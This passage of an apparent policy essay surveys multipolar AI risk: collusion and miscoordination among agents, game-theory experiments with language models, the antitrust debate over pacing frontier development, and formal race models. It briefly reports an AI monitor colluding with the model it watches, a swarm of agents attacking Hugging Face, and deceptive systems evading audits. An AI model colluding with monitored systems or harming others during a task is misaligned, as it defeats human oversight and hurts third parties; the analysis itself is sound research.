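Copies of the same model may have a way to cooperate without binding promises. Some decision theorists argue that an agent facing a near-copy of itself should reason that the copy will probably make the same choice. Take the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, in which mutual caution pays 5 each, mutual haste pays 1 each, and a player that hurries alone gets 6 and leaves the other with −2. If q is the probability that the copy makes the same choice, caution is better when

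5q − 2(1 − q) > q + 6(1 − q),

which means when q is above two thirds. Other decision theorists reject this reasoning because one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's. The argument also gets weaker for systems from different developers, since they are likely to resemble each other less.

### Three ways to fail and seven causes

Hammond and colleagues wrote their report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research in this field. They divide failures into three kinds according to what the agents want and whether people want them to cooperate:

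- **Miscoordination** happens when agents have the same goal but choose actions that don't fit together.
- **Conflict** happens when agents have different goals and miss an outcome that would have been better for some of them and worse for none. It covers overfishing as well as war.
- **Collusion** happens when agents cooperate although people want them to compete or to check one another.

Hammond and colleagues illustrated miscoordination with two copies of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 that acted as drivers. They trained one to move right for an emergency vehicle, as in the United States, and the other to move left, as in India. The models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations without this training and in 31 of 40 with it. The experiment shows that two models can coordinate worse after each learns a sensible rule. It doesn't measure how common such clashes are, because the researchers set this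 one up on purpose.

They expect miscoordination to decline as models get better at communicating. Conflict and collusion could get worse, because a more capable agent is also better at pursuing goals that clash with other people's.

Collusion matters for safety because developers increasingly use AI models to test and monitor other models, and a monitor that cooperates with the model it watches offers no protection. Software has already produced something like collusion in markets, even without advanced AI. German petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017, and investigators found that this raised profit margins by 28 percent in local markets with only two sellers.

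The report also names seven risk factors that can lead to these failures:

| Risk factor | How it leads to harm |
|---|---|
| **Information asymmetries** | Agents hide or lack information, so they misjudge one another or fail to agree. |
| **Network effects** | A small change in some agents, or in who is connected to whom, changes how the whole group behaves. |
| **Selection pressures** | Training or customer choice favours agents with harmful habits, such as excessive competitiveness. |
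| **Destabilising dynamics** | Agents react to one another in a feedback loop, as trading programs did in the stock market crash of May 2010. |
| **Commitment and trust** | Agents can't make promises that others believe, or they make threats that they can't take back. |
| **Emergent agency** | Harmless systems combine into a group with dangerous abilities or goals. |
| **Multi-agent security** | Attackers use many agents at once, or one compromised agent spreads the damage to others. |

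The production web involves at least two of these factors. Competition selects for companies with less oversight, and the boards can't make promises to one another that would let them all slow down.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review that draws on this list, claims that tests of single agents can't predict failures such as collusion. That is too strong as a general rule for interactions. In the bargaining example, separate tests would show that A's agent claims 60 and B's claims 50, and anyone who saw both results could add the two claims. The developers in that case lack each other's results. Collusion and cascades of errors are harder to predict from separate tests, because they may depend on behaviour that appears only when the agents meet.

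### Whether people need to do this research

Companies already have a commercial reason to make their systems follow instructions, so Critch argues that an extra researcher will usually accomplish more by working on bargaining and cooperation than on alignment. He doesn't want existing alignment researchers to switch. Christiano doubts that most of the technical work Critch recommends would help much, and thinks alignment research is the easiest way to reduce the sacrifices needed to preserve human values.

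Another objection is that aligned AI systems could do the work themselves. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, suggested that people could ask their first aligned systems to design more cooperative ones. She added that uncooperative systems might want to become cooperative if there was even a small chance that others would do the same. Shulman likewise thought that smart, aligned systems could handle the technical side and that the more important coordination problems would arise earlier, between people.

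This works only if the help arrives before the first high-stakes encounter. Companies deploy agents to negotiate and trade long before those agents are good enough to redesign themselves, and if two military systems misjudge a threat, there is no time for research. The results of Stastny and colleagues also give reason to doubt that agents will become cooperative on their own, since a flexible agent loses out to a stubborn one. But Kosoy and Shulman may be right about much of the advanced theory, in which case the most urgent tasks for people are more modest. Developers could test their agents with one another's, settle rules for the most dangerous encounters, and keep people in charge of irreversible decisions.

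### Experiments with language models

Many experiments on cooperation leave out interactions between different developers' models, which matter most when there are several developers. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), researchers had five commercial models, including ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas in five languages, but each model played only against itself. Such an experiment can measure how cooperative a model is with a copy of itself, but it can't detect conflicts between agents from different developers.

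Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros mixed models from different developers in a 2025 study of repeated prisoner's dilemmas. According to a summary in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made nearly 32,000 decisions in evolutionary tournaments, where strategies that score well become more common. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against those that betrayed it. OpenAI's models kept cooperating, which was disastrous against hostile opponents, while Anthropic's Claude adapted. A developer that trains its model to cooperate with everyone may therefore help a less scrupulous rival. *AI Arms and Influence* reports similar differences between newer models in simulated nuclear crises.

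How agents are connected can matter as much as which model they use. *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (2026) put models from four developers into the same networks, where agents repeatedly chose between cooperating and acting selfishly. Mistral's model cooperated 94 to 100 percent of the time and Microsoft's Phi-3 only 28 to 37 percent. Google's Gemma 3 cooperated 44 percent of the time in a network of tight clusters, 53 percent in one with a few highly connected hubs and 81 percent in one with random links. A developer that tested Gemma 3 only in the random network would have greatly overestimated its cooperation in the other two. All four are small models well behind the frontier, so the exact rates are weak evidence about today's best systems.

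Memory can have an even larger effect. In one of the games in *The Memory Curse* (2026), OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 87 percent of the time when it remembered no earlier rounds, 99 percent when it remembered one, and only 25 percent when it remembered 80. Google's Gemma-3-12B cooperated almost every time at every memory length, so a long memory doesn't reduce cooperation in all models. The results for GPT-OSS-20B also varied a lot between the three runs, and the models had to answer without reasoning step by step. Still, a short test of GPT-OSS-20B would have missed the drop in cooperation.

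*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) examines whether agents respond to a shared danger, using a collective-risk game in which players pay into a common fund and may lose the money they kept if the fund misses its target. Suppose each player has 40 and must pay 20 for the group to reach the target. If everyone pays, each keeps 20. If the group misses the target, a player that paid nothing keeps 40 with probability 1 − p, where p is the risk of losing everything. That player averages less than 20 only if p is above one half, so a group should pay when the risk is high and save its money when the risk is low.

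The researchers put different models in the same group and varied the risk from zero to certainty, but the models' behaviour didn't change with it. Payments from models that pay whatever the risk don't show that they have understood the danger, though they may look cooperative when the danger is real. The researchers also simulated which models would spread if the ones that earned most became more common. At moderate and high risk, the winner in a population of only one group was different from the winner in a larger population.

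Language-model agents also seem to be softer negotiators than people. In the conquest game in *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), players race to reach secret objectives and can make private, non-binding deals. The agents accepted 67.6 percent of deals without a counteroffer, compared with 56.3 percent for human players, and were more reliable partners. Changing the agents' instructions in light of these differences raised their win rate from 22.2 to 32.7 percent. A company whose agents negotiate for money would have the same reason to change its agents' instructions, so this reliability may not last once agents compete commercially.

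All of these are games with invented stakes, and the models may behave differently when they control real money or computers. The most alarming case outside the laboratory so far is the OpenAI swarm's attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, which shows that a group of agents can cause serious harm that no operator intended. But the agents all came from one developer, so the attack provides little evidence about how systems with different training and owners would treat one another. Having one developer also made the attack easier to deal with, because OpenAI could examine and restrict all the agents itself. If the agents had come from five competing companies, all five would have had to share their records and agree on what to change.

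## The view that rivalry and open release protect better than coordination

Unlike OpenAI, Hugging Face had to work out from the outside what the agents that attacked it had done. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* (2026), it used GLM, a Chinese open-weight model, to decode the attack because the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude models blocked its questions about cybersecurity. If that account is right, Hugging Face recovered from one developer's failure with the help of another developer's open model.

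People who favour rivalry and open release expect more cases like this. They think many developers can check one another, expose one another's failures and spread the means of defence. They also think no single company or government should decide what everyone else may build. But a model that answers a defender's questions will usually answer an attacker's too, so their case depends on whether defenders or attackers gain more from wide access.

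### How developers could protect one another

*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay from the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that funds research on emerging technology, argues largely from the risks of having a single centre. It warns that one organisation could permanently impose its values on everyone, stagnate as large institutions often do, and attract ruthless people to its top jobs. It also acknowledges that having many developers is dangerous, because more people could get biological and cyber weapons, and developers could get stuck in races that none of them wants.

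The essay also argues that one organisation would put less effort into looking for faults than a whole industry does, so a deceptive AI system would be more likely to fool it. If three teams each have an independent 30 percent chance of missing a hidden fault, the chance that all three miss it is under 3 percent (0.3³), but it stays near 30 percent if they share the same blind spots. A reader of the essay similarly suggested that AI systems debating each other in front of a human judge seem less likely to collude if their designs are unrelated.

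Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that limiting who can build powerful AI makes society less resilient, meaning less able to withstand harm and recover from it. Limits leave fewer models, so more products depend on each one and a single flaw can expose them all, as when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Narayanan and Kapoor would also put many defences outside the model. A request for a sales email doesn't show whether the sender is a business or a fraudster, but an email filter can check where the message came from and where its links lead.

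The argument relies on AI changing society over decades, because organisations adopt new technology slowly. If change comes faster, institutions will have much less time to adapt. Slow adoption by customers also wouldn't protect anyone from a dangerous system still inside a developer's laboratory.

Rivals could also restrain whichever developer is strongest. A developer with twice the power of each of its four rivals could beat any one of them, but the four would outmatch it two to one if they joined forces. But they would have to notice the threat and act in time. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, an attack that lands before the defences are ready succeeds, however many undefended rivals there are.

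### The cartel charge and the question of motive

In his September essay, Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that competing developers could discuss joint limits on how fast they develop AI. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). Critics called the proposed arrangement a cartel, a group of competitors that agree to limit output or keep prices high.

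The best-known of these critics is David Sacks, who was the White House AI czar until March 2026 and chairs the president's council of science advisers. According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), he told the two companies to go ahead and slow down, but to stop asking for a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". Some of the critics' arguments are about the companies' motives and others are about how pacing would affect competition, and the two kinds need separate evidence.

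The critics mostly point to money as the motive. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) says Anthropic lost between $10 billion and $15 billion from 2021 to 2025 and projects a loss of about $14 billion for OpenAI in 2026. The American Conservative argues that pacing would let both companies spend less on training without fear of being overtaken. *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* (Doescher, 2026) claims that Anthropic can't afford to lose its place in an effective oligopoly unless its revenue keeps accelerating. Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, notes that Amodei was worried enough to call for a slowdown but not enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing (Karpf, 2026, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*).

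Sacks proposed a test of the companies' motives. Slowing down without demanding new rules would earn them goodwill, while refusing would show that they were after regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulator. The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* also quotes him saying that caution was "simply good business", since the companies could face huge product-liability claims after a cyberattack and customers want predictable models.

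Anthropic has since passed part of that test. By the end of November it had postponed a training run, adopted its 14-day waiting period and begun working with embedded evaluators, though no law required it to. But it was still asking for a law, and if the delay set the frontier back by only a few days, as the AI Futures Project estimates, Anthropic gave up fairly little to show good faith. Amodei replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission.

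A federal bill that Anthropic drafted, which leaked in September, is also ambiguous evidence of the company's motives. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi complains that the bill was too weak to justify overriding state laws. That weakness counts against the idea that Anthropic wanted the heaviest possible regulation to keep competitors out, but a large company can also benefit from a weak national law that replaces stricter state laws. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the company supports overriding state safety laws only in return for a very strong federal standard, and promised to revise the text.

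Amodei's motives wouldn't settle whether pacing is a good idea, because a rule would have the same effects even if he were entirely sincere. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) discusses those motives using the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "Bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported bans on Sunday liquor sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because the bans removed legal competition. Il Foglio thinks Amodei plays both parts.

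### What pacing would do to competition

Il Foglio argues that pacing would raise rivals' costs. A company that voluntarily accepts a burden gains an advantage if the government then imposes it on everyone else and they find it harder to bear.

Audits could work this way because much of their cost is fixed. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it, or $200 million a year. That would be 0.4 percent of revenue for a company that sells $50 billion a year, but half the revenue of one that sells $400 million. A rule that covered only frontier developers would not apply to the smaller company until it tried to reach the frontier. If reaching the frontier cost $5 billion a year, the audit would add 4 percent to that, a small burden compared with the cost of chips. The government could remove most of this burden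 by paying for evaluations itself.

Waiting for approval could do more damage. In August, Sacks predicted that mandatory testing before release would become a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American motor vehicle offices known for their queues (Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026)). A large company can sell its older models while it waits, but a start-up may have nothing else to sell. Anthropic's draft bill avoids a general queue. As Cimino describes it, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block a dangerous model and support the request with an independent evaluator's assessment.

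Whether pacing protects the leaders also depends on whom it slows. If a follower is four months behind and a rule halves only the leader's speed, the follower gains half a month's progress every month and catches up in eight months. If the rule halves both speeds, the follower stays just as far behind in capability and needs eight months instead of four to reach the leader's present level. A limit that applies only at the frontier therefore erodes the leaders' advantage.

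The critics have a stronger case on open-weight models. Developers can't recall these models or make users observe a waiting period, so a law that required both would in effect ban open release above some level of capability, even if unintentionally. Townhall adds that this would hurt Meta in particular, because Meta competes with Anthropic and OpenAI partly through open models.

Checking compliance also creates a risk of collusion. The American Conservative compares Amodei's evaluators with the published freight rates of American railways, which made it hard for members of a railway cartel to undercut one another in secret. Like members of a cartel, developers can trust each other's restraint only if they can detect cheating. An evaluator can reduce this risk by reporting only whether a developer met the safety rule, without revealing its prices, customers or product plans. Amodei asks for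 a "narrow waiver" covering only certain conversations about safety.

Critics also question whether the evaluators are independent. Sacks doubts METR's independence. The American Conservative says METR gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. A public agency could avoid much of this dispute by choosing the evaluators and paying them from a levy on every developer.

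The critics disagree about what should replace Amodei's plan. Sacks would rely on the market and product liability. Constantin notes that from 9 December the European Union will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so injured people won't have to prove negligence. Liability gives companies a reason to prevent ordinary harm, but it works less well for a catastrophe that costs more than a company can pay. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a 1 percent chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, but the company can lose only its $1 trillion, so its own expected loss is $10 billion and it has too little reason to be careful. Anthropic would have both regulation and liability, and Cimino says the draft bill preserves liability under state common law.

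Others who distrust the companies want more government. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can cause a race to the bottom, but he doesn't want the industry to police itself. He points out that bank supervisors are effective because serious penalties back them up. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, also wants regulation but doesn't want to leave its design to Anthropic and OpenAI. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the antitrust exemption "a ruse" but say properly structured safety talks are still possible. A law with penalties and publicly chosen evaluators would answer many of these critics, though it would not satisfy Sacks.

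### Building defences instead

Supporters of pluralism would rather spend money on making attacks fail. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued in *My Techno-Optimism* (2023) for speeding up technologies that favour defence over attack, such as better cybersecurity and protection against airborne disease.

The Foresight Institute's essay first recommends software that can survive a break-in, such as designs like seL4. seL4 is a small program at the core of an operating system that controls which parts of a computer can use which others. Each part gets only the permissions it needs, so an attacker who takes over one part can't easily reach the rest. Mathematicians can prove that this separation holds. Vehicles and other autonomous systems that used seL4 also withstood attacks in a test by DARPA, the American military research agency. AI companies could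 use the same principle to confine their agents.

The essay also recommends letting far more people look for faults, because users often find problems that a developer's own testers missed. It suggests rewards for software flaws that AI systems discover, and it proposes that the National Security Agency tell American companies about the flaws it knows of before making them public. Open safety tools also help more people find faults. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, has published Inspect, its software for testing models, so that small developers don't have to write their own.

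Smaller developers need computers and data as well as tools. The National AI Research Resource, an American pilot programme that began in 2024, gives researchers access to both. The Foresight essay suggests that encryption could let several organisations train a model together without sharing their data, but it notes that the most ambitious methods are still impractical for large AI systems. It also proposes funding AI forecasters that continually update their predictions about coming dangers, so that institutions can respond sooner.

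Foresight spends $3 million to $5 million a year on grants in this area. If The American Conservative is right about the Accenture contract, Anthropic will pay one evaluator at least 40 times that. Foresight isn't the only funder, but grants this small could not produce defences for a whole economy in a year or two.

None of this work conflicts with pacing. Amodei himself expects well-built AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against badly built ones. A slower pace would give defenders more time to build and install defenses, unless the rules also kept useful models from them.

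### When attack is cheaper than defence

The case for pluralism is weakest when a capability makes attack much easier than defence. In the earlier example, ten developers with a 2 percent chance each of causing a catastrophe produced a combined risk of about 18 percent. But developers are unlikely to be equally careful. If nine of them have a 0.2 percent chance each and the tenth has a 10 percent chance, everyone faces a combined risk of about 12 percent, most of it from the tenth. Making the nine careful developers perfectly safe would lower the total only to 10 percent, but making the tenth as careful as the others would lower it to 2 percent.

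A pluralist can reply that an accident at one developer need not become a global disaster if others can contain it. If they contain a share c of accidents, each developer's chance of causing a disaster falls from 2 percent to 2 × (1 − c) percent. For ten developers to be as safe as a single one whose accidents nobody could contain, c has to be about 90 percent, and for a hundred developers, about 99 percent.

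The pluralist can also question the 2 percent risk for a single developer, because it might make more mistakes if no competitor could expose them. If its risk were 18 percent, concentrating the work would be no safer. That is a good argument against a monopoly, but pacing would leave all ten developers in business. If a common rule cut each one's risk from 2 percent to 1 percent, the total risk would fall from 18 percent to just under 10 percent. To reject pacing, a pluralist has to show that the rule wouldn't reduce the risk, or that its harm to competition and defence would outweigh the reduction.

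How many accidents others can contain depends on the kind of attack. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that better tools for finding software flaws could help attackers at first and defenders later. In a simple version, each side independently finds a share x of the flaws in a program, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. The share left for the attacker to use is

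x(1 − x).

If attackers and defenders each independently find 10 percent of the flaws in a piece of software, attackers can use the 9 percent that defenders missed. That share rises to 25 percent when each side finds half the flaws, then falls back to 9 percent when each finds 90 percent. Giving everyone much better tools can therefore make software safer in the end, although the transition is more dangerous. Hospitals and small firms that are slow to install fixes would remain exposed for longer.

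Biology offers no such reassurance. A person who releases a dangerous virus has to succeed once, while defenders may have to protect billions of people, and nobody can send a software update to the human immune system. If a defence takes D months to deploy after a capability first appears, and the least careful developer gets the capability after L months, people are exposed for

D − L

months whenever D is larger. With a lag of six months, a software fix that takes four arrives in time, but a vaccine that takes 24 leaves people exposed for 18 months. If the first developer publishes the capability immediately, the lag is zero and the exposure lasts the full 24.

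Pluralists can shorten D by preparing before the capability exists, for instance with cleaner indoor air, stocks of good masks and systems that detect new diseases early. They can also leave dangerous knowledge out of open models. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed text about potentially dangerous biology from a model's training data. The model kept its other abilities and resisted extensive attempts to train the missing knowledge back in. But it could still use dangerous information included in a prompt, so an attacker with the right documents could get around the protection. The method also works only if every capable developer that releases open models uses it.

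## Do near-equal developers race or hold back? Formal models

The arguments for and against a common rule both depend on a guess about what close rivals do when nobody makes them slow down. In the earlier two-developer example, what they did depended on how much a disaster would harm each of them. Economists and AI researchers have built more detailed models, in which developers may watch one another, change speed or learn to make AI safer. These models use assumed numbers rather than measurements of how AI companies behave, so they are more useful for showing how a mechanism works than for predicting what a company will do.

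### Cutting corners to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

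A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team's AI works, the first team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number μ measures how much skill matters, and when it is large, skipping precautions rarely changes who wins.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If they all choose the same s, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers s by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth se. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

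se/μ = 1/n, or s = μ/(en).

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take full precautions. With enmity (e) at 1 and μ at 2, two teams take full precautions, but five teams choose a safety level of 0.4 and run a 60 percent risk of disaster. If enmity fell to 0.4, the five teams would also take full precautions.

Knowing more makes things worse. With the same e and μ, the formulas give these risks:

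| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

When capabilities are public, the leading team takes only as many precautions as it can without being overtaken. Its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e. With e at 1, a lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of 0.3 and a 70 percent chance of disaster. Disaster is most likely when teams are nearly equal, because the lead is small.

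More teams usually mean more risk. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With e at 0.5 and μ at 5, the risk is 3 percent for two teams and about 1.3 percent for five.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result about the number of firms using a different model, in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, they put more of the total into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

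Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win (UChicago Harris, 2026; two of the three economists work at the school). This is one possible reason executives warn about AI while building it as fast as they can.

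In the model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but in a market with few firms they can also make it safer, because each firm can do more safety work. A cap on resources such as computing power could therefore increase the danger when there are few firms.

### When rivals can respond to each other

In both models, firms choose only once, but real developers can speed up or slow down in response to a rival. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any moment, to anything from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the total progress it has made.

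A safety threshold represents the level of capability that alignment research and public institutions can handle. It rises at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1. There is no risk while both firms are at or below the threshold. When the more advanced firm is above it, both firms face a hazard, the rate at which disaster arrives given that none has happened yet. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

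If a firm has capability A and its rival has capability B, the firm earns profit at the rate

exp(αA − βB).

Each firm's profit rises at rate α with its own progress and falls at rate β with its rival's progress. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. They discount future profit at rate r.

The simplest case has a constant hazard λ whenever the leading firm is above the threshold. Suppose the firms start level, exactly at the threshold. If they both advance at speed g, they never go above it. Their profits grow at the rate g(α − β), and each firm is worth

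1 / (r − g(α − β))

times its current yearly profit. If both race instead, profits grow at the faster rate α − β, but the hazard reduces the value of future profit just as extra discounting would. Each firm is then worth

1 / (r + λ − (α − β)).

Joint pacing pays at least as much as joint racing when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the profit growth the firms give up by pacing together. If g is 0.5 and α − β is 0.04, it is 2 percent a year.

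To see what happens above 2 percent, let α be 0.10, β 0.06 and r 0.08. If the hazard is 3 percent a year, each firm is worth 16.7 years of current profit when both pace and 14.3 when both race. Both prefer pacing, but Fudenberg and Koh show that racing can still be an equilibrium:

| Yearly hazard above the threshold | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β), here 2 percent | Only racing |
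| Between the two values | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α, here 5 percent | Only pacing |

Below 2 percent, pacing breaks down because either firm can do better by racing alone. A firm that races alone faces no more risk than if both raced, and earns at least as much profit, because its rival can't go faster than it does.

Between 2 and 5 percent, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. If two firms are level and only one slows down, the other goes above the threshold anyway, so the slower firm loses profit and gains no safety. A firm that is slightly ahead can gain some safety by slowing down until its rival catches up, but slowing down alone costs it 5 percent a year in profit growth. If its rival slows down too, the cost falls to 2 percent, because the rival's progress reduces its profits less quickly.

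The gain from racing can be small. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, when a leader's rival always races, the leader is worth only about 1.5 percent more if it races too than if it slows down until the rival catches up, but that is enough to keep both firms racing. Above the upper value, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium.

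In the middle region, the firms play a stag hunt over time. Each firm can hold back as long as the other does, and threaten to race forever if the other races. The threat is credible because both firms racing is also an equilibrium.

Restraint can also come too late, because a pause doesn't remove the danger from systems already above the threshold. The firms remain at risk until safety catches up. With the same numbers and a 3 percent hazard, two evenly matched firms prefer to wait if safety would take less than about 3.4 years to catch up, and to race if it would take longer. Such firms would not voluntarily wait for the many years of safety work that Lifland thinks necessary.

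Faster safety progress makes restraint more attractive because the firms give up less growth by pacing. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the two boundaries fall from 2 and 5 percent to 0.8 and 2 percent, and pacing becomes the only remaining outcome at a 3 percent hazard. This is a reason to fund alignment research even if developers respond to better safety methods by going faster, because they would still go no faster than safety allows.

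The 2 percent figure depends on how much profit firms expect from racing, so it is not an estimate of how much danger would make AI companies cautious. If α − β were 0.4 instead of 0.04, the lower boundary would be 20 percent a year. But the firms in the model care only about their own lost profits. Executives who also cared about the people a disaster would harm would slow down at a lower hazard.

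### When rivals can't see each other's progress

Developers use new models internally before releasing them, so a rival may learn about an advance months later. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag, L, between developing a capability and deploying it. A firm that secretly starts racing builds a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can respond, and keeps that lead even if the rival also races.

Pacing fails below the lower boundary and survives above the upper one, whatever the lag. In the middle region, it survives only if the lag is short enough. With the same numbers and a 3 percent hazard, the longest lag that allows pacing is about 6.3 years. With a 2.2 percent hazard, it is only about 1.1 years, because the firms have less to lose from a race. These limits are long because profits in the example grow slowly. If every yearly rate were ten times as high, the limits would fall to about seven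 and a half months and six weeks.

Information about rivals helps in Fudenberg and Koh's model but makes things worse in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose only once, so a team that learns a rival is close can only cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can see a rival cheat and race in response, which gives the rival a reason not to cheat. Developers who release several AI models a year are more like Fudenberg and Koh's firms. But if one last advance would decide the race, a developer that discovered a rival's cheating afterwards could no longer respond, and Armstrong and colleagues' model would be the better guide.

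### A prize for arriving first

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a lead raises profits gradually. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds a large commercial prize, which is more likely to go to a company that arrives early. The companies are going through a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human experts in every field.

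Each company chooses what share of its computing power to spend on capability research. A fixed 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. A slower company accumulates more safety knowledge before it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends more months at each level, exposed to the remaining danger. The model sums the hazard over the whole period to get a total, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H). A 75 percent probability corresponds to an H of about 1.39.

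Gan's central quantity is the value of a month, V, which is how much H falls if all the companies take one month longer. Take three companies. If one of them waits alone, H falls by only V/3, because each company is responsible for a third of the hazard. Waiting also costs it 0.25 percent in discounting and, with Gan's numbers, another 2.5 percent from worse odds of winning the prize. It therefore waits only if

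V/3 ≥ 0.25% + 2.5%, or V ≥ 8.25%.

Under a common rule, all three companies wait together. H falls by the full V, and one of them still gets the prize, so they lose only through discounting. Waiting is worthwhile if V is at least 0.25 percent. A racing company therefore needs a month's delay to add 33 times as much safety before waiting is worthwhile as the three would need under the common rule.

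| | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They choose separately, but the prize doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The 69 months in this table is a result that depends on assumed inputs. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would choose to spend 50 percent on research.

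A share of 0.06 percent is nearly a complete halt at first. But Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so after 69 months the companies have almost 3,000 times as much as at the start, and 0.06 percent of that is more than their original total.

Racing differs from the common rule because speed earns a prize and because each company counts only a third of the hazard. Removing the prize first closes 91 percent of the gap in catastrophe probability. Removing it after the other cause closes only 39 percent, because the two effects multiply each other. The two figures average 65 percent, which makes the prize the larger cause. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the average falls to 44 percent and the prize becomes the smaller cause.

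### One company's restraint, more companies and full openness

If only one of the three companies limits its research to the share set by the common rule, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about 27 percent of the reduction if all three followed the same limit. If one company adopts a looser limit of 5 or 10 percent, it achieves a similar fraction of the reduction from a common rule at that level.

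UChicago Harris reported a more hopeful result from the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, which is that if one company credibly commits to go slowly, its rivals should slow down too. Gan finds that this depends on the size of the prize and the number of companies. When one of N nearly identical companies slows down slightly, its rivals slow down only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times B, where B is what a company keeps if it survives without winning. With two companies, the rival always slows down a little. With three, the prize has to be more than three times B, and with four, more than eight times. If the prize is below the threshold, the rivals speed up. Gan's main example is exactly at the threshold for three companies, so a slight slowdown by one company doesn't affect its rivals' speed, although a large one makes them slow down.

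More companies make the race faster and more dangerous:

| Companies | Computing power for capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 11% | 53% |
| Three | 50% | 75% |
| Four | 95% | 81% |

Each additional company is another rival that might take the prize, and it reduces every other company's share of the total hazard. These figures assume that the industry's total hazard at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of companies. If each new company adds its own hazard instead, companies may do less research as their number grows, but the total risk still rises from one company to five in every case Gan calculates.

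This supports the case for fewer developers, but Gan also has a result that favours openness. If every company publishes all its capability findings immediately, they all work from one shared frontier. No company can get ahead, so speed no longer improves its odds of winning the prize. Each company's research also moves everyone's arrival date and everyone's hazard in the same proportion, so the company weighs the full danger against the full benefit. Companies then choose the same total amount of research as under the common rule, without being required to.

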